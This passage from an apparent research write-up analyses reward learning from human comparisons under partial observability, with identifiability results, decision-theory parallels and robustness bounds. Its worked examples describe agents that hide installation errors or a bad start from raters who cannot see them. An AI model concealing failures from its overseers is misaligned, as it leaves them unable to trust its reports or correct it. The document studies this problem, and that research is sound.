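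The variance penalty is also larger for outcomes that the rater considered unlikely. This rater gives A a third of the probability of B, so A's possible returns span a range three times as wide and have nine times the variance. If all returns within each range are equally likely and $\tau = 1$, the penalty lowers A from 3 to 1.5 and B from 1 to 0.83. Rewriting then scores 0.75 and patching 0.83, so the penalty makes the assistant choose patching, the worse policy.

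*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimises worst-case regret over all rewards within a chosen distance of the learned one. The policy relies on the learned reward when this distance is small and hedges more as it grows. If the learned reward came from a naive learner, the distance would have to be large enough to include the rater's true return. The developer could not tell from the feedback that the naive estimate for A is too low by 1.5.

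None of these rules reliably prevents concealment. In the first CUDA setting, suppose we knew the value of a hidden failure and assumed only that neither kind of success added negative value to that of the drivers. Logging openly could then be better than hiding errors by up to 10.5, or worse by up to 9.5. An agent that minimised its maximum regret would hide errors 47.5 per cent of the time, because the compatible returns include those of a rater who likes the suppressed command for its own sake.

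Ruling that rater out would help more. If we assume that a success with errors suppressed is never worth more than an open one, and a hidden failure is never worth more than a logged one, hiding errors is never better than logging them. But we still couldn't tell from the feedback whether the agent should attempt the installation or stop after the drivers. With a suspicion of 0.5, the returns of stopping and of a hidden failure add up to −4, so a rater who valued a hidden failure below −7.5 would value stopping above 3.5, which is the value of attempting the installation and logging any errors.

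## Whether the rater's beliefs can be learned from the same feedback

In the worked cases, the belief-aware learner had a correct belief matrix, which real developers do not have. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* likewise assumes that the learner knows everything about how the rater forms judgements except the values behind them. Lang and colleagues suggest that developers could try to learn the beliefs instead of specifying them. The rater's beliefs affect every choice that involves something hidden, but the choices also depend on returns, and different combinations of beliefs and returns can lead to the same choices.

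### Different raters who make the same choices

Suppose outcomes a and c look the same to the rater, while b looks different. Here are two possible raters:

| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a when the outcome could be a or c | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Return of a | 10 | 0 |
| Return of b | 4 | 4 |
| Return of c | 0 | 15 |
| Observation return of the unclear outcome | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 3 |
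| Best outcome | a | c |

Both raters expect a return of 3 from the unclear outcome and 4 from b, so with β = 1 both choose b with probability 0.731. A learner that estimates beliefs and returns together therefore cannot determine from these comparisons which description is correct, however many it collects.

Knowing the beliefs would not have been enough here, because the learner would still have only one equation for two unknowns, the returns of a and c. But the trade-off is also a problem in cases where knowing the beliefs would have been enough.

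One such case is the noisy view, where the learner worked out that b was worth 3 more than a because it knew that the rater gave a probability $q = 2/3$ to whichever outcome their impression suggested. For any $q$, the two observation returns differ by $(2q - 1)(R(b) - R(a))$, and the feedback shows that this product is 1. A rater with $q = 0.9$ would have to value b at 1.25 more than a, and one with $q = 0.6$ at 5 more. A rater with $q = 1/3$ takes each impression as evidence for the opposite outcome, and would have to value b at 3 less than a. All of these raters would make exactly the same choices as the original one.

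The CUDA example has a less peculiar version. A log that shows only the drivers has an observation return of $1 - p_H(5 + r)$, where $p_H$ is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure and $r$ is their dislike of concealment. The original rater had $p_H = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, so $p_H(5 + r)$ was 3. A rater with $p_H = 0.75$ and $r = -1$ gives the same product. This second rater is more suspicious but slightly prefers not to see error messages. They value a hidden failure at −3 and a logged one at −4, so an agent that hides its errors is doing what they want. The learner can't tell this rater from one who wants errors logged, even if it already knows the value of stopping after the drivers and of both kinds of success.

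### Relabelling the hidden trajectories

There is a general recipe for constructing such pairs of raters. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be a permutation matrix, which puts the trajectories in a different order. Apply it to the returns and reorder the columns of the belief matrix in the same way:

$$G' = \mathbf{P}G, \qquad \mathbf{B}' = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{P}^{T}$$

Because $\mathbf{P}^T\mathbf{P}$ is the identity,

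$$\mathbf{B}'G' = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{P}^{T}\mathbf{P}G = \mathbf{B}G$$

Every observation return and every choice probability stays the same. If $\mathbf{P}$ swaps two trajectories, the new rater always believes in and values the second as much as the old rater did the first.

The algebra also works if we replace $\mathbf{P}$ with any invertible matrix $\mathbf{M}$ whose rows sum to one and $\mathbf{P}^T$ with $\mathbf{M}^{-1}$, as long as $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{M}^{-1}$ has no negative entries. This covers the noisy-view raters with $q = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, whose beliefs are stronger or weaker than the original rater's rather than swapped.

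A relabelling matters only if the learner would allow both the new returns and the new beliefs. If the learner assumes that returns are time-separable, $\mathbf{P}G$ must be a sum of state rewards, which can rule out relabellings. In the coding assistant example with four trajectories, the rater can't tell a slow rewrite from a slow patch. Suppose a rewrite is worth 1, a patch 0, a working program 3 and a slow one 1. The slow rewrite then has a return of 2 and the slow patch 1. Swapping those returns would make a rewrite worse than a patch when the program is slow, but the visible cases show that a rewrite is better by 1 when the program works, and no table of state rewards allows both.

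This limits the error from not knowing the rater's beliefs, though it doesn't reveal them. If the rater gives a slow program a 0.6 probability of being a rewrite, its observation return is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. A learner that doesn't know the 0.6 can conclude that the slow patch is worth between 0.6 and 1.6 and that the slow rewrite is worth exactly 1 more than the patch.

A learner might assume that the rater never believes in a trajectory that contradicts what they saw. If the rater's view is a deterministic function of the trajectory, only trajectories that look the same to the rater can then be swapped. If the rater sees everything, no two trajectories look the same, so none can be swapped. The result that full observation suffices therefore also relies on assuming that raters believe what they see.

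### Which beliefs the feedback can refute

Let $h$ be the list of observation returns that the learner infers from the choices. An assumed belief matrix $\mathbf{B}'$ conflicts with the feedback only if no table of state rewards $R'$ satisfies $\mathbf{B}'\mathbf{\Gamma}R' = h$.

When the rater has a deterministic view and choices are one-step, the naive learner's estimate fits the feedback under any beliefs that don't contradict the observations. So if a rater has a deterministic view of each answer from a language model, comparisons of whole answers can't refute any hypothesis about what the rater thinks is hidden, unless the developer also restricts the reward in some other way.

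Testing a belief requires more observation sequences than the state rewards can fit. The delay case, in which a status light doesn't show whether a busy system is testing or retrying a connection, has eight. Let $p$ be the probability that testing continues at each step, and $1 - p$ the probability that retrying does. The true value is 0.9. A learner that assumes another value can still choose rewards that fit *soss* and *soos*, and then check their prediction for *sooo*:

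| Assumed $p$ | Reward for testing | Reward for retrying | Predicted return of *sooo* | Return inferred from the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | −1 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | −1.8 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| 0.6 | 11.5 | −8.5 | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 4 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The feedback refutes 0.8 and 0.6. In general, rewards that fit the first two sequences predict a return for *sooo* of

$$4.5 + \frac{6}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

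This formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1 - p$, and only 0.9 and 0.1 give 11.8. So the learner can work out how much the two activities differ in duration, but not which one lasts longer. Someone who likes tests and thinks tests run for a long time makes the same choices as someone who likes retries and thinks retries run for a long time. If the system can choose between the two activities, a learner that picks the wrong description will train it to keep retrying failed connections.

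The test is also fragile. The other seven sequences fit any value of $p$ except 0.5, so only *sooo* can rule out the wrong values. Even that works only because a single number determines the rater's beliefs after every observation. If $p$ is 0.6, the probability of testing after *sooo* is 0.69, which conflicts with the return of 11.8 when the rewards are wrongly taken to be 11.5 and −8.5. If that belief could take any value, a probability of 0.62 would reproduce the return with the same wrong rewards, and the conflict would disappear.

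If the rater can hold any beliefs consistent with the observations, the feedback gives only inequalities. Each observation return must lie between the lowest and highest returns of the trajectories that could have produced that observation. For the original coding assistant, whose rater values a running program at 1.5 and a crash at 0, either the working rewrite or the slow patch is worth at least 1.5, and the other is worth at most 1.5.

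A conflict with the data doesn't show which assumption is wrong. A developer who saw a mismatch for *sooo* could blame either the assumed beliefs or the assumption that rewards add up over time.

### When the beliefs make no difference

Sometimes the learner can find the best policy without knowing the beliefs. In the NumPy example, the rater's trust $p_D$ is the probability they give to a quiet success when the log shows only Python. The learner knows from other logs that stopping after Python is worth 1, a verbose success 5 and a failed installation 0. If the rater's trust is 0.9, the Python-only log has an observation return of 5.5. Let $v$ be the value of a quiet success. Then

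$$p_D\,v + (1 - p_D) \times 1 = 5.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 1 + \frac{4.5}{p_D}$$

Since $p_D$ can't exceed 1, $v$ is at least 5.5. With an even chance of success, installing NumPy quietly is worth at least 2.75, compared with 2.5 for a verbose installation and 1 for stopping. So quiet installation is best, whatever the rater's level of trust.

This doesn't work for a distrustful rater. At a trust of 0.1, the observation return is only 1.5, and $v = 1 + 0.5/p_D$ could be any value from 1.5 up. If the developer thought the rater's trust was above 0.125, the learner would assign a quiet success a lower value than a verbose one.

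### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The problem also arises when outcomes are not hidden. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers inferring what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming that the person is rational. It describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $f$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $f(R) = \pi$.

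Their first theorem states that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it, they let $f$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. So without an assumption about the planner, knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation reveals nothing about the person's reward. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever policy an AI system then follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

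A planner that ignores its input is an absurd account of a human being. One would expect a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, to exclude it. The second and more surprising part of the paper argues that it doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and point to three simple pairs:

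| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A short program can construct any of these pairs from the person's policy. Another short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair, including the simplest one, by applying the planner to the reward. So none of the three pairs can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

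They argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For instance, people change how much they will pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This half of the argument is a conjecture with qualitative support, but a further result doesn't depend on it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

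For the fixed rater, the planner consists of the choice rule and the beliefs. If we assume the Boltzmann rule, we can eliminate the pairs in the table, because a rater who valued everything equally would choose at random, and one who preferred worse options would break the rule. But leaving only the beliefs free can have similar effects. The noisy-view rater with $q = 1/3$ has exactly the opposite preferences to the original. In the delay case, "$p$ is 0.9 and tests are good" is not a longer description than "$p$ is 0.1 and retries are good". Armstrong has also pointed out that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones in which people are fully rational. The equivalent here is the naive learner's estimate, which needs no description of the rater's beliefs, so a preference for simplicity would favour it even when it is wrong.

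### Replies to the argument

Some objections concern how simplicity is measured. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign. They also argue that counting a program's running time doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but it would allow mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in others.

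Physics has a similar ambiguity but succeeds anyway, because physicists mostly want predictions. They divide the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate version of that division has a "law" that produces the whole observed history from any starting point. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but either theory will do for prediction. Preferences are different because an AI system acts on them. The two raters at the start of this section will always make the same choices, but a system that gives the second rater what the first one wants has picked the second rater's worst outcome.

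A more practical response is to accept that some assumption is necessary and work out how wrong it can safely be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for the behavioural models most common in research on inferring rewards from behaviour. For each model, it gives necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a person's actual policy can differ from the model before the inferred reward is wrong.

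Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion. They argue that inference needs *normative assumptions* about what kinds of reward are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people explained why an agent had gone to one place to eat instead of another, without being told what the agent knew. Some suggested that it didn't know a doughnut shop was open, and others that it preferred a different doughnut shop. Explanations based on false beliefs and on preferences both received higher ratings than those based on inconsistency over time. The participants easily thought of reasonable explanations, but they couldn't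 tell from the behaviour which one was right.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own example is a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his manner that he has the tens. Her reward function in the second case is the negative of her reward function in the first. They note that we could probably tell which is true by watching her play when she knew Bob's hand, or by examining the procedure she uses to decide. But examining the procedure helps only if we know what its parts mean, for instance that a variable named after the cards really represents the cards.

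### The same problem in decision theory

Decision theorists met a version of this problem decades earlier. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's choices between bets satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as though maximising expected utility,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

where $f(s)$ is what bet $f$ pays in state $s$ of the world. Savage also proved that the probabilities $P$ are unique. This seemed to show that one can read people's beliefs from their choices.

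The uniqueness depends on $u$ having no separate dependence on $s$, so that a given prize has the same utility in every state. Suppose utility may depend on the state, and take any other distribution $Q$ that gives positive probability to the same states. Define

$$v(x, s) = \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(x)$$

Then $Q(s)\,v(f(s), s) = P(s)\,u(f(s))$ in every state, so the person's choices fit $Q$ and $v$ exactly as well as $P$ and $u$. For example, we can double a state's probability if we also halve the utility of everything that happens in it.

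Robert Aumann raised the issue in a letter to Savage in 1971. In his example, a man's wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss, and he chooses her survival because money will mean little to him if she dies. Someone who ignored this would conclude that he thinks her chances are better than even. Savage replied that one can define the prizes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state, even if this means imagining that the woman dies and yet returns to her husband in good health.

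Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed in 1983 how to recover unique probabilities when utility does depend on the state. Their method needs additional data on the person's preferences in hypothetical situations where the probabilities of the states are given, and an axiom that links those preferences to the actual ones. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the problem remains even if a person's choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and illustrated it with bets in two currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen, and someone with a constant utility for dollars considers the two rates equally likely. A yen is worth twice as many dollars at the first rate. If we assumed that yen had the constant utility, we would infer from the person's bets in yen that they considered the first rate twice as likely as the second.

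*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that some pairs of probabilities and utilities determine the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent, because they describe people with different degrees of belief. It therefore rejects, for these pairs, the view that they are just different ways of summarising the same choices, with no further fact about which is correct. For the rater, the difference also matters in practice, since the best policy depends on what the rater wants to happen and not on what they expect.

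Savage's assumption can't help the learner. In a bet, the prize is separate from the state of the world, so it makes sense to assume that $100 is worth the same in both states. But the rater is uncertain about the same thing they care about, the hidden trajectory. If its value didn't depend on which trajectory occurred, all trajectories would have the same return.

### Asking raters what they believe

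If the comparisons can't separate beliefs from returns, the developer needs other evidence about one of them, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the rater. In the delay case, the learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, and asking whether tests usually run longer than retries would decide between them. This works because "tests" and "retries" refer to particular hidden states, while the comparisons are symmetric between the two states.

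This assumes that the rater and developer mean the same thing by those words, that the rater answers sincerely, and that the rater's choices are based on the stated belief. People can say that a hidden failure is 30 per cent likely and then judge the log as if the possibility had not occurred to them. Asking may also change the answer, since a question about suppressed error messages could make a trusting rater suspicious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even people's assessments of their own values depend on the order of the questions. The developer also cannot ask about everything, since a complete description of the rater's belief needs a probability for almost every trajectory that could have produced the log.

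### Scored forecasts

To encourage careful and honest answers, a developer could pay raters according to the accuracy of their forecasts. Suppose the rater reports a probability $q$ that a log hides a failure. Someone then investigates and sets $x$ to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the rater receives $1 - (x - q)^2$. A rater whose real belief is $p_H$ expects to receive

$$1 - p_H(1-q)^2 - (1-p_H)\,q^2$$

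This is highest at $q = p_H$, so honesty pays best.

The calculation assumes that the rater wants to maximise expected money and that money is worth the same to them whether or not there was a hidden failure. Aumann's objection applies to the second assumption. If a hidden failure would leave the rater with a broken computer to repair, money might be worth twice as much to them. Their best report would then be $2p_H/(1 + p_H)$, so a rater who believed 0.5 would report 0.67. Paying the rater in chances to win a fixed prize would correct for risk aversion, but not for this difference in the value of money.

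Somebody also has to find out what really happened, which is possible for only a sample of cases if investigating hidden outcomes takes a lot of work. Raters who see how their forecasts scored will learn from the results. After fifty forecasts their beliefs may be more accurate, but they are no longer the beliefs behind the comparisons already collected.

### Tests with known outcomes

A developer can also measure the returns separately and deduce the beliefs. If the first rater from the start of this section sees all three outcomes in full, their choices will reveal returns of 10, 4 and 0, up to a constant. The unclear outcome has an observation return of 3 on the same scale. If $q$ is the belief in a, then $10q + 0 \times (1 - q) = 3$, so $q = 0.3$. The second rater's choices would reveal returns of 0, 4 and 15, so their $q$ would be 0.8.

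Economists have used the same logic. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning a game. The researchers could do this because they had good reason to treat the reward as known (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it). They also restricted the form the beliefs could take.

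The method assumes that a rater's values stay the same when hidden things become visible. But someone who minds a suppressed error message in theory may mind it more on seeing one. The method also requires the rater to have understood the full record, which is doubtful for a log of several thousand lines. If three or more trajectories with different returns look alike, one observation return gives only one equation for two or more unknown probabilities. To apply the results to cases that nobody has examined in full, the developer has to assume that the rater forms beliefs in the same way there.

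Measuring how often raters guess the hidden outcome correctly would be easier but less informative. Two raters who are both right 70 per cent of the time would have different belief matrices if one were 70 per cent sure in every case and the other completely certain.

### Assuming that the rater reasons well

The remaining option is to calculate the rater's beliefs instead of measuring them, assuming that the rater uses Bayes' rule and knows how the environment works. How well this works depends on the case. In the delay case, Lang and colleagues assume that the rater also knows the system's policy. This fixes $p$ at 0.9 and rules out the swapped description, which would require the rater to be wrong about which activity lasts longer.

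In the noisy case, suppose the rater knows that the impressions are right two times out of three, but the learner doesn't know how likely the rater thought each outcome was beforehand. An impression of b must then raise the rater's belief that the outcome is b. Since the rater prefers "looks like b" to "looks like a", b must be better than a, but the learner can't tell by how much. The difference is 3 if the rater initially gave b a probability of 0.5, and 7.7 if they gave it 0.9.

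For the coding assistant, assuming that the rater follows Bayes' rule does not by itself restrict what they could believe about a running program. Depending on how often they expected the assistant to rewrite programs, their probability that a running program was a rewrite could be anything from 0 to 1. If they expected rewrites 80 per cent of the time instead of 40, for example, that probability would be 0.67 instead of 0.25.

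One could also determine the prior by assuming that the rater's expectations about the system are accurate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the equivalent assumption in economics, that people's subjective probabilities match the actual ones. Researchers can then estimate the actual probabilities from data and treat them as known. But a fixed rater's accurate expectations can become inaccurate as soon as training changes the system.

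## How far errors about the rater spoil the result

A developer can ask raters what they believe, test them on known outcomes or assume that they reason well, but the resulting belief matrix will still contain errors. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns, as long as the ambiguity is zero. The less the rater's observations reveal, the smaller the errors in the matrix must be, and if the observations reveal very little, no realistic measurement of the rater's beliefs is accurate enough.

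### The robustness theorem

Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the rater's true belief matrix and $\mathbf{B} + \mathbf{\Delta}$ the one the learner uses. The size of a list of returns, $\|G\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The size of a matrix, $\|\mathbf{\Delta}\|$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch such a list. The learner works out the observation returns from the rater's choices, then picks the returns $\tilde G$ that make $(\mathbf{B} + \mathbf{\Delta})\tilde G$ as close as possible to those observation returns.

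Theorem 5.4 assumes that $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$ and that $\|\mathbf{\Delta}\|$ is at most some sufficiently small number $\rho$. The detailed version, Theorem C.23, gives the bound

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\,Q(X,Y), \qquad Q(X,Y) = XY\,(12XY^2 + 1)$$

$X$ and $Y$ concern only return functions that state rewards can produce. $Y$ is the largest factor by which $\mathbf{B}$ can stretch such a function, and $X$ is the square of the largest factor by which reversing $\mathbf{B}$ can magnify an error. The same bound applies to the error in the learner's estimate of each policy's value. The learner may overestimate the policy it considers best and underestimate the truly best one, each by up to the bound, so the policy it considers best can fall short by at most twice the bound.

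A wrong matrix can also hide a failure of the zero-ambiguity condition. Suppose the rater's impressions of two outcomes, a and b, are right only half the time, so they contain no information. The rater is then indifferent between the two impressions, however much better b is. If the learner's matrix instead puts their accuracy at 51 per cent, the matrix is invertible, and the learner infers a unique answer, that a and b are equally good, with no sign that the feedback was uninformative.

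### Why the error grows with the inverse

If the belief matrix is square and invertible, the learner solves $(\mathbf{B} + \mathbf{\Delta})\tilde G = \mathbf{B}G$. Subtracting $(\mathbf{B} + \mathbf{\Delta})G$ from both sides and inverting gives

$$\tilde G - G = -(\mathbf{B} + \mathbf{\Delta})^{-1}\,\mathbf{\Delta}\,G$$

The mistake about beliefs causes an error of $\mathbf{\Delta}G$ in the predicted observation returns, and the inverse then magnifies it. When the rater believes nearly the same thing after every observation, even large differences in return have little effect on the observation returns. The inverse magnifies those small effects to recover the original differences, and it magnifies the errors too.

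For this square case, Remark C.24 of Lang and colleagues gives a simpler bound on the error in any policy's value:

$$|J_{\tilde G}(\pi) - J_G(\pi)| \le 2\rho\,\|\mathbf{B}\|\,\|G\|\,\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\|^2 \qquad \text{if } \rho \le \frac{1}{2\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\|}$$

We can apply it to the noisy view from the worked cases, where the rater initially considers a and b equally likely and then gets an impression of one or the other. If the impression is right with probability $q$, then $\|\mathbf{B}\| = 1$ and $\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\| = 1/(2q - 1)$. A learner that assumes $q'$ instead of $q$ makes an error of size $\rho = 2|q' - q|$.

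| | Right 2/3 of the time | Right 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the inverse | 3 | 50 |
| Largest $\rho$ allowed | 1/6 | 0.01 |
| Bound from Remark C.24 | $18\rho\|G\|$ | $5000\rho\|G\|$ |
| Bound from the error formula | $6\rho\|G\|$ | $100\rho\|G\|$ |
| Inferred advantage of b (truly 3) if $q'$ is half a percentage point too low | 3.09 | 6 |

The fourth row shows that the published bound is looser than necessary. Within the allowed range, $(\mathbf{B} + \mathbf{\Delta})^{-1}$ is at most twice as large as $\mathbf{B}^{-1}$, so the error formula gives a bound of $2\rho\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\|\|G\|$. The general theorem is looser still. For the rater who is right two times out of three, it gives a bound of $981\rho\|G\|$ and applies only up to $\rho = 0.027$.

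But the problem with the 51 per cent rater would remain even with tighter bounds. The largest error the bound allows for this rater, half a percentage point, doubles the inferred advantage of b. An error of just over one point would put $q'$ below 0.5, and the learner would conclude that a was better. Measuring the rater's accuracy with a standard error of half a point would take about 10,000 tests with known outcomes. So although the return is identifiable in principle, a developer could not rely on the estimate.

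Errors of a few percentage points can also reverse a conclusion when the rater sees more than this. In the example of the bad start, states a and b look alike, a is worth −10 and b is worth 1. After a single unclear observation, the rater believes there is a 0.5 probability that the start was in b. If the learner assumes this probability is 0.45, it infers that a is worth 1 and b about −11. It then trains the system to skip b, which hides the bad start, just as a naive learner would. The reversal happens because recovery fails at a probability of 0.474, which lies between the assumed 0.45 and the true 0.5.

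### How many comparisons the inversion needs

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, but the inverse magnifies sampling errors too. The table shows how many comparisons of the same pair the learner needs to estimate the advantage of b with a standard error of 10 per cent, even if it knows the rater's beliefs exactly:

| | Learner has a record of the impressions | Learner knows only which outcomes it compared |
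|---|---|---|
| Right 2/3 of the time | 510 | 5,700 |
| Right 51% of the time | 111,000 | 278 million |

The second column is so much worse because the learner also has to undo the averaging over impressions.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, how efficiently a learner can recover scores from comparisons depends on the margin, or how decisively one option beats the other, and on how well the comparisons connect the options. Poor observations reduce the margin. With full observation, the rater would prefer b to a in 95 per cent of comparisons. If the recorded impressions are right only 51 per cent of the time, "looks like b" wins only 51.5 per cent of the comparisons available to the learner.

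More data does help with the rater's random mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 comparisons with Boltzmann noise, which made 33.6 per cent of the labels differ from those of a noiseless rater. The relationship between training and reward kept the same form as without noise, although the fit was slightly less tight. The theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before this pattern appears. If the belief matrix is wrong, however, more comparisons make the learner more certain of the observation returns, but it still converts them into the wrong returns.

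### Raters who don't follow the assumed choice rule

The robustness theorem covers errors in the beliefs but not in the choice rule. A wrong value for the sensitivity $\beta$ is still harmless, but only if the true sensitivity is the same in every comparison.

The NumPy example shows what other errors can do. A log that shows only Python could mean that the agent stopped there, worth 1, or installed NumPy quietly, worth 6, and a rater with a trust of 0.9 expects 5.5. With an even chance of success, the learner switches from quiet to verbose installation if it values a quiet success below 5. Suppose it knows the 0.9 but wrongly assumes that the rater follows the standard rule:

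| How the rater judges the Python-only log | Apparent value of the log | Inferred value of a quiet success | Policy the learner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its expected return | 5.5 | 6 | Quiet installation |
| By its most likely explanation | 6 | 6.6 | Quiet installation |
| By its expected return minus one standard deviation | 4 | 4.3 | Verbose installation |
| By its worst explanation | 1 | 1 | Verbose installation |
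| By its expected return, but with half the usual sensitivity | 2.75 | 2.9 | Verbose installation |

The third rater wants the same outcomes as the first but dislikes not knowing which of them occurred. The two explanations differ by 5, so the standard deviation is 1.5, and subtracting only 0.6 of it would be enough to change the learner's policy. The learner mistakes the rater's dislike of uncertainty for a low opinion of quiet installations.

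If these raters had seen everything, the first four would have made identical choices, because they differ only in how they handle uncertainty. Hidden information therefore adds ways for the choice rule to be wrong. The first four also pass the consistency check on closed loops of comparisons, since each assigns a single value to each log, so only the fifth rater could fail it. The figures for the fifth rater assume that the learner compares the Python-only log with just an empty log. Comparisons with other logs would give conflicting values.

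Some raters don't assign each log a single value. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C and C over A) when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A rater's beliefs could also depend on which logs are compared. In the CUDA example, an error message in one log might remind the rater that an error could have been suppressed in the other. If the rater's suspicion rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of the log that showed only the drivers would fall from −2 to −4.4, below the −4 of a logged failure. A belief matrix can't describe this rater because it has one row per observation, not one per pair of observations.

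### Raters who make no mistakes

If the coding assistant's rater saw everything and never made a mistake, the learner would get only the order of A (rewritten, working), B (patched, slow) and C (rewritten, crashed). Suppose the learner then fits the Boltzmann rule, starting from equal returns and seeing each pair equally often. By symmetry, its estimated return for B stays exactly halfway between those for A and C throughout training. The learner therefore assigns the same value to patching and rewriting, whatever the rater's real returns are.

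Skalse and colleagues prove that a rater who ranks lotteries over trajectories by expected return reveals the return function, up to a constant and a positive scale. An observation with several possible explanations is such a lottery. Suppose the learner shows this rater a rewrite without its result, and the rater knows that such rewrites work half the time. The rater values it at 1.5 and so prefers it to a slow patch, which is worth 1. A rater with returns of 3 for a working rewrite, 2 for the patch and 0 for a failed rewrite would prefer the patch. The learner can therefore find out which policy is best by hiding the result, although it could not do so under full observation. But this works only because the learner knows what the rater believes about the hidden result.

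### Misspecification when learning from demonstrations

Most of the theory on wrong models of human choice concerns demonstrations. In that setting, called inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches how someone acts and infers the reward behind it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed behaviour the standard models tolerate:

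| What the learner assumes | Error | Does it still find the best policies? | Does it still rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choices | Wrong $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann choices | The person follows another rule, but takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Yes | No |
| Optimal choices | Any error | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Either of these | Wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities | No guarantee | No guarantee |

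The encouraging result in the second row doesn't carry over to comparisons of finished trajectories. Someone deciding whether to rewrite a program has already taken the risk of a crash into account, so their most frequent action reveals the best policy. A rater comparing a working program with a crashed one hasn't weighed that risk, so the learner has to do it, using how much the trajectories differ in return.

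*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a later paper by Skalse and Abate (2024), measures how large the errors can be, using a distance between reward functions that ranges from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the assumed behaviour depends continuously on the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can cause an error arbitrarily close to 1. One reason is that two people with opposite preferences both act almost randomly if they barely care about the outcome, so a small change in behaviour can make one look like the other. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause an error of 0.5, which means the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one.

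This is consistent with Lang and colleagues' finding that small errors have small effects, because the two results hold different things fixed. Skalse and Abate consider disturbances of a fixed size, which can outweigh sufficiently weak preferences. An error in the belief matrix multiplies the returns, so it affects weak preferences less, and the bound shrinks along with $\|G\|$.

However, an error that is small compared with $\|G\|$ can still be large compared with the difference in value between two policies, because $\|G\|$ includes large returns that cancel in the value of a policy. For example, an even gamble between 100 and −100 is worth 0, which is less than a certain return of 1. If the learner estimates the chance of winning at 51 per cent, it values the gamble at 2 and chooses it.

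When the rater can't see everything, errors in the transition probabilities can affect the result in two ways, because the learner may also use these probabilities to calculate the rater's beliefs. An error in the discount factor can also change the result. In the example of the bad start, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9 infers that b is worth 10 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the remaining functions must still include the true reward.

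### How training affects evaluators' accuracy

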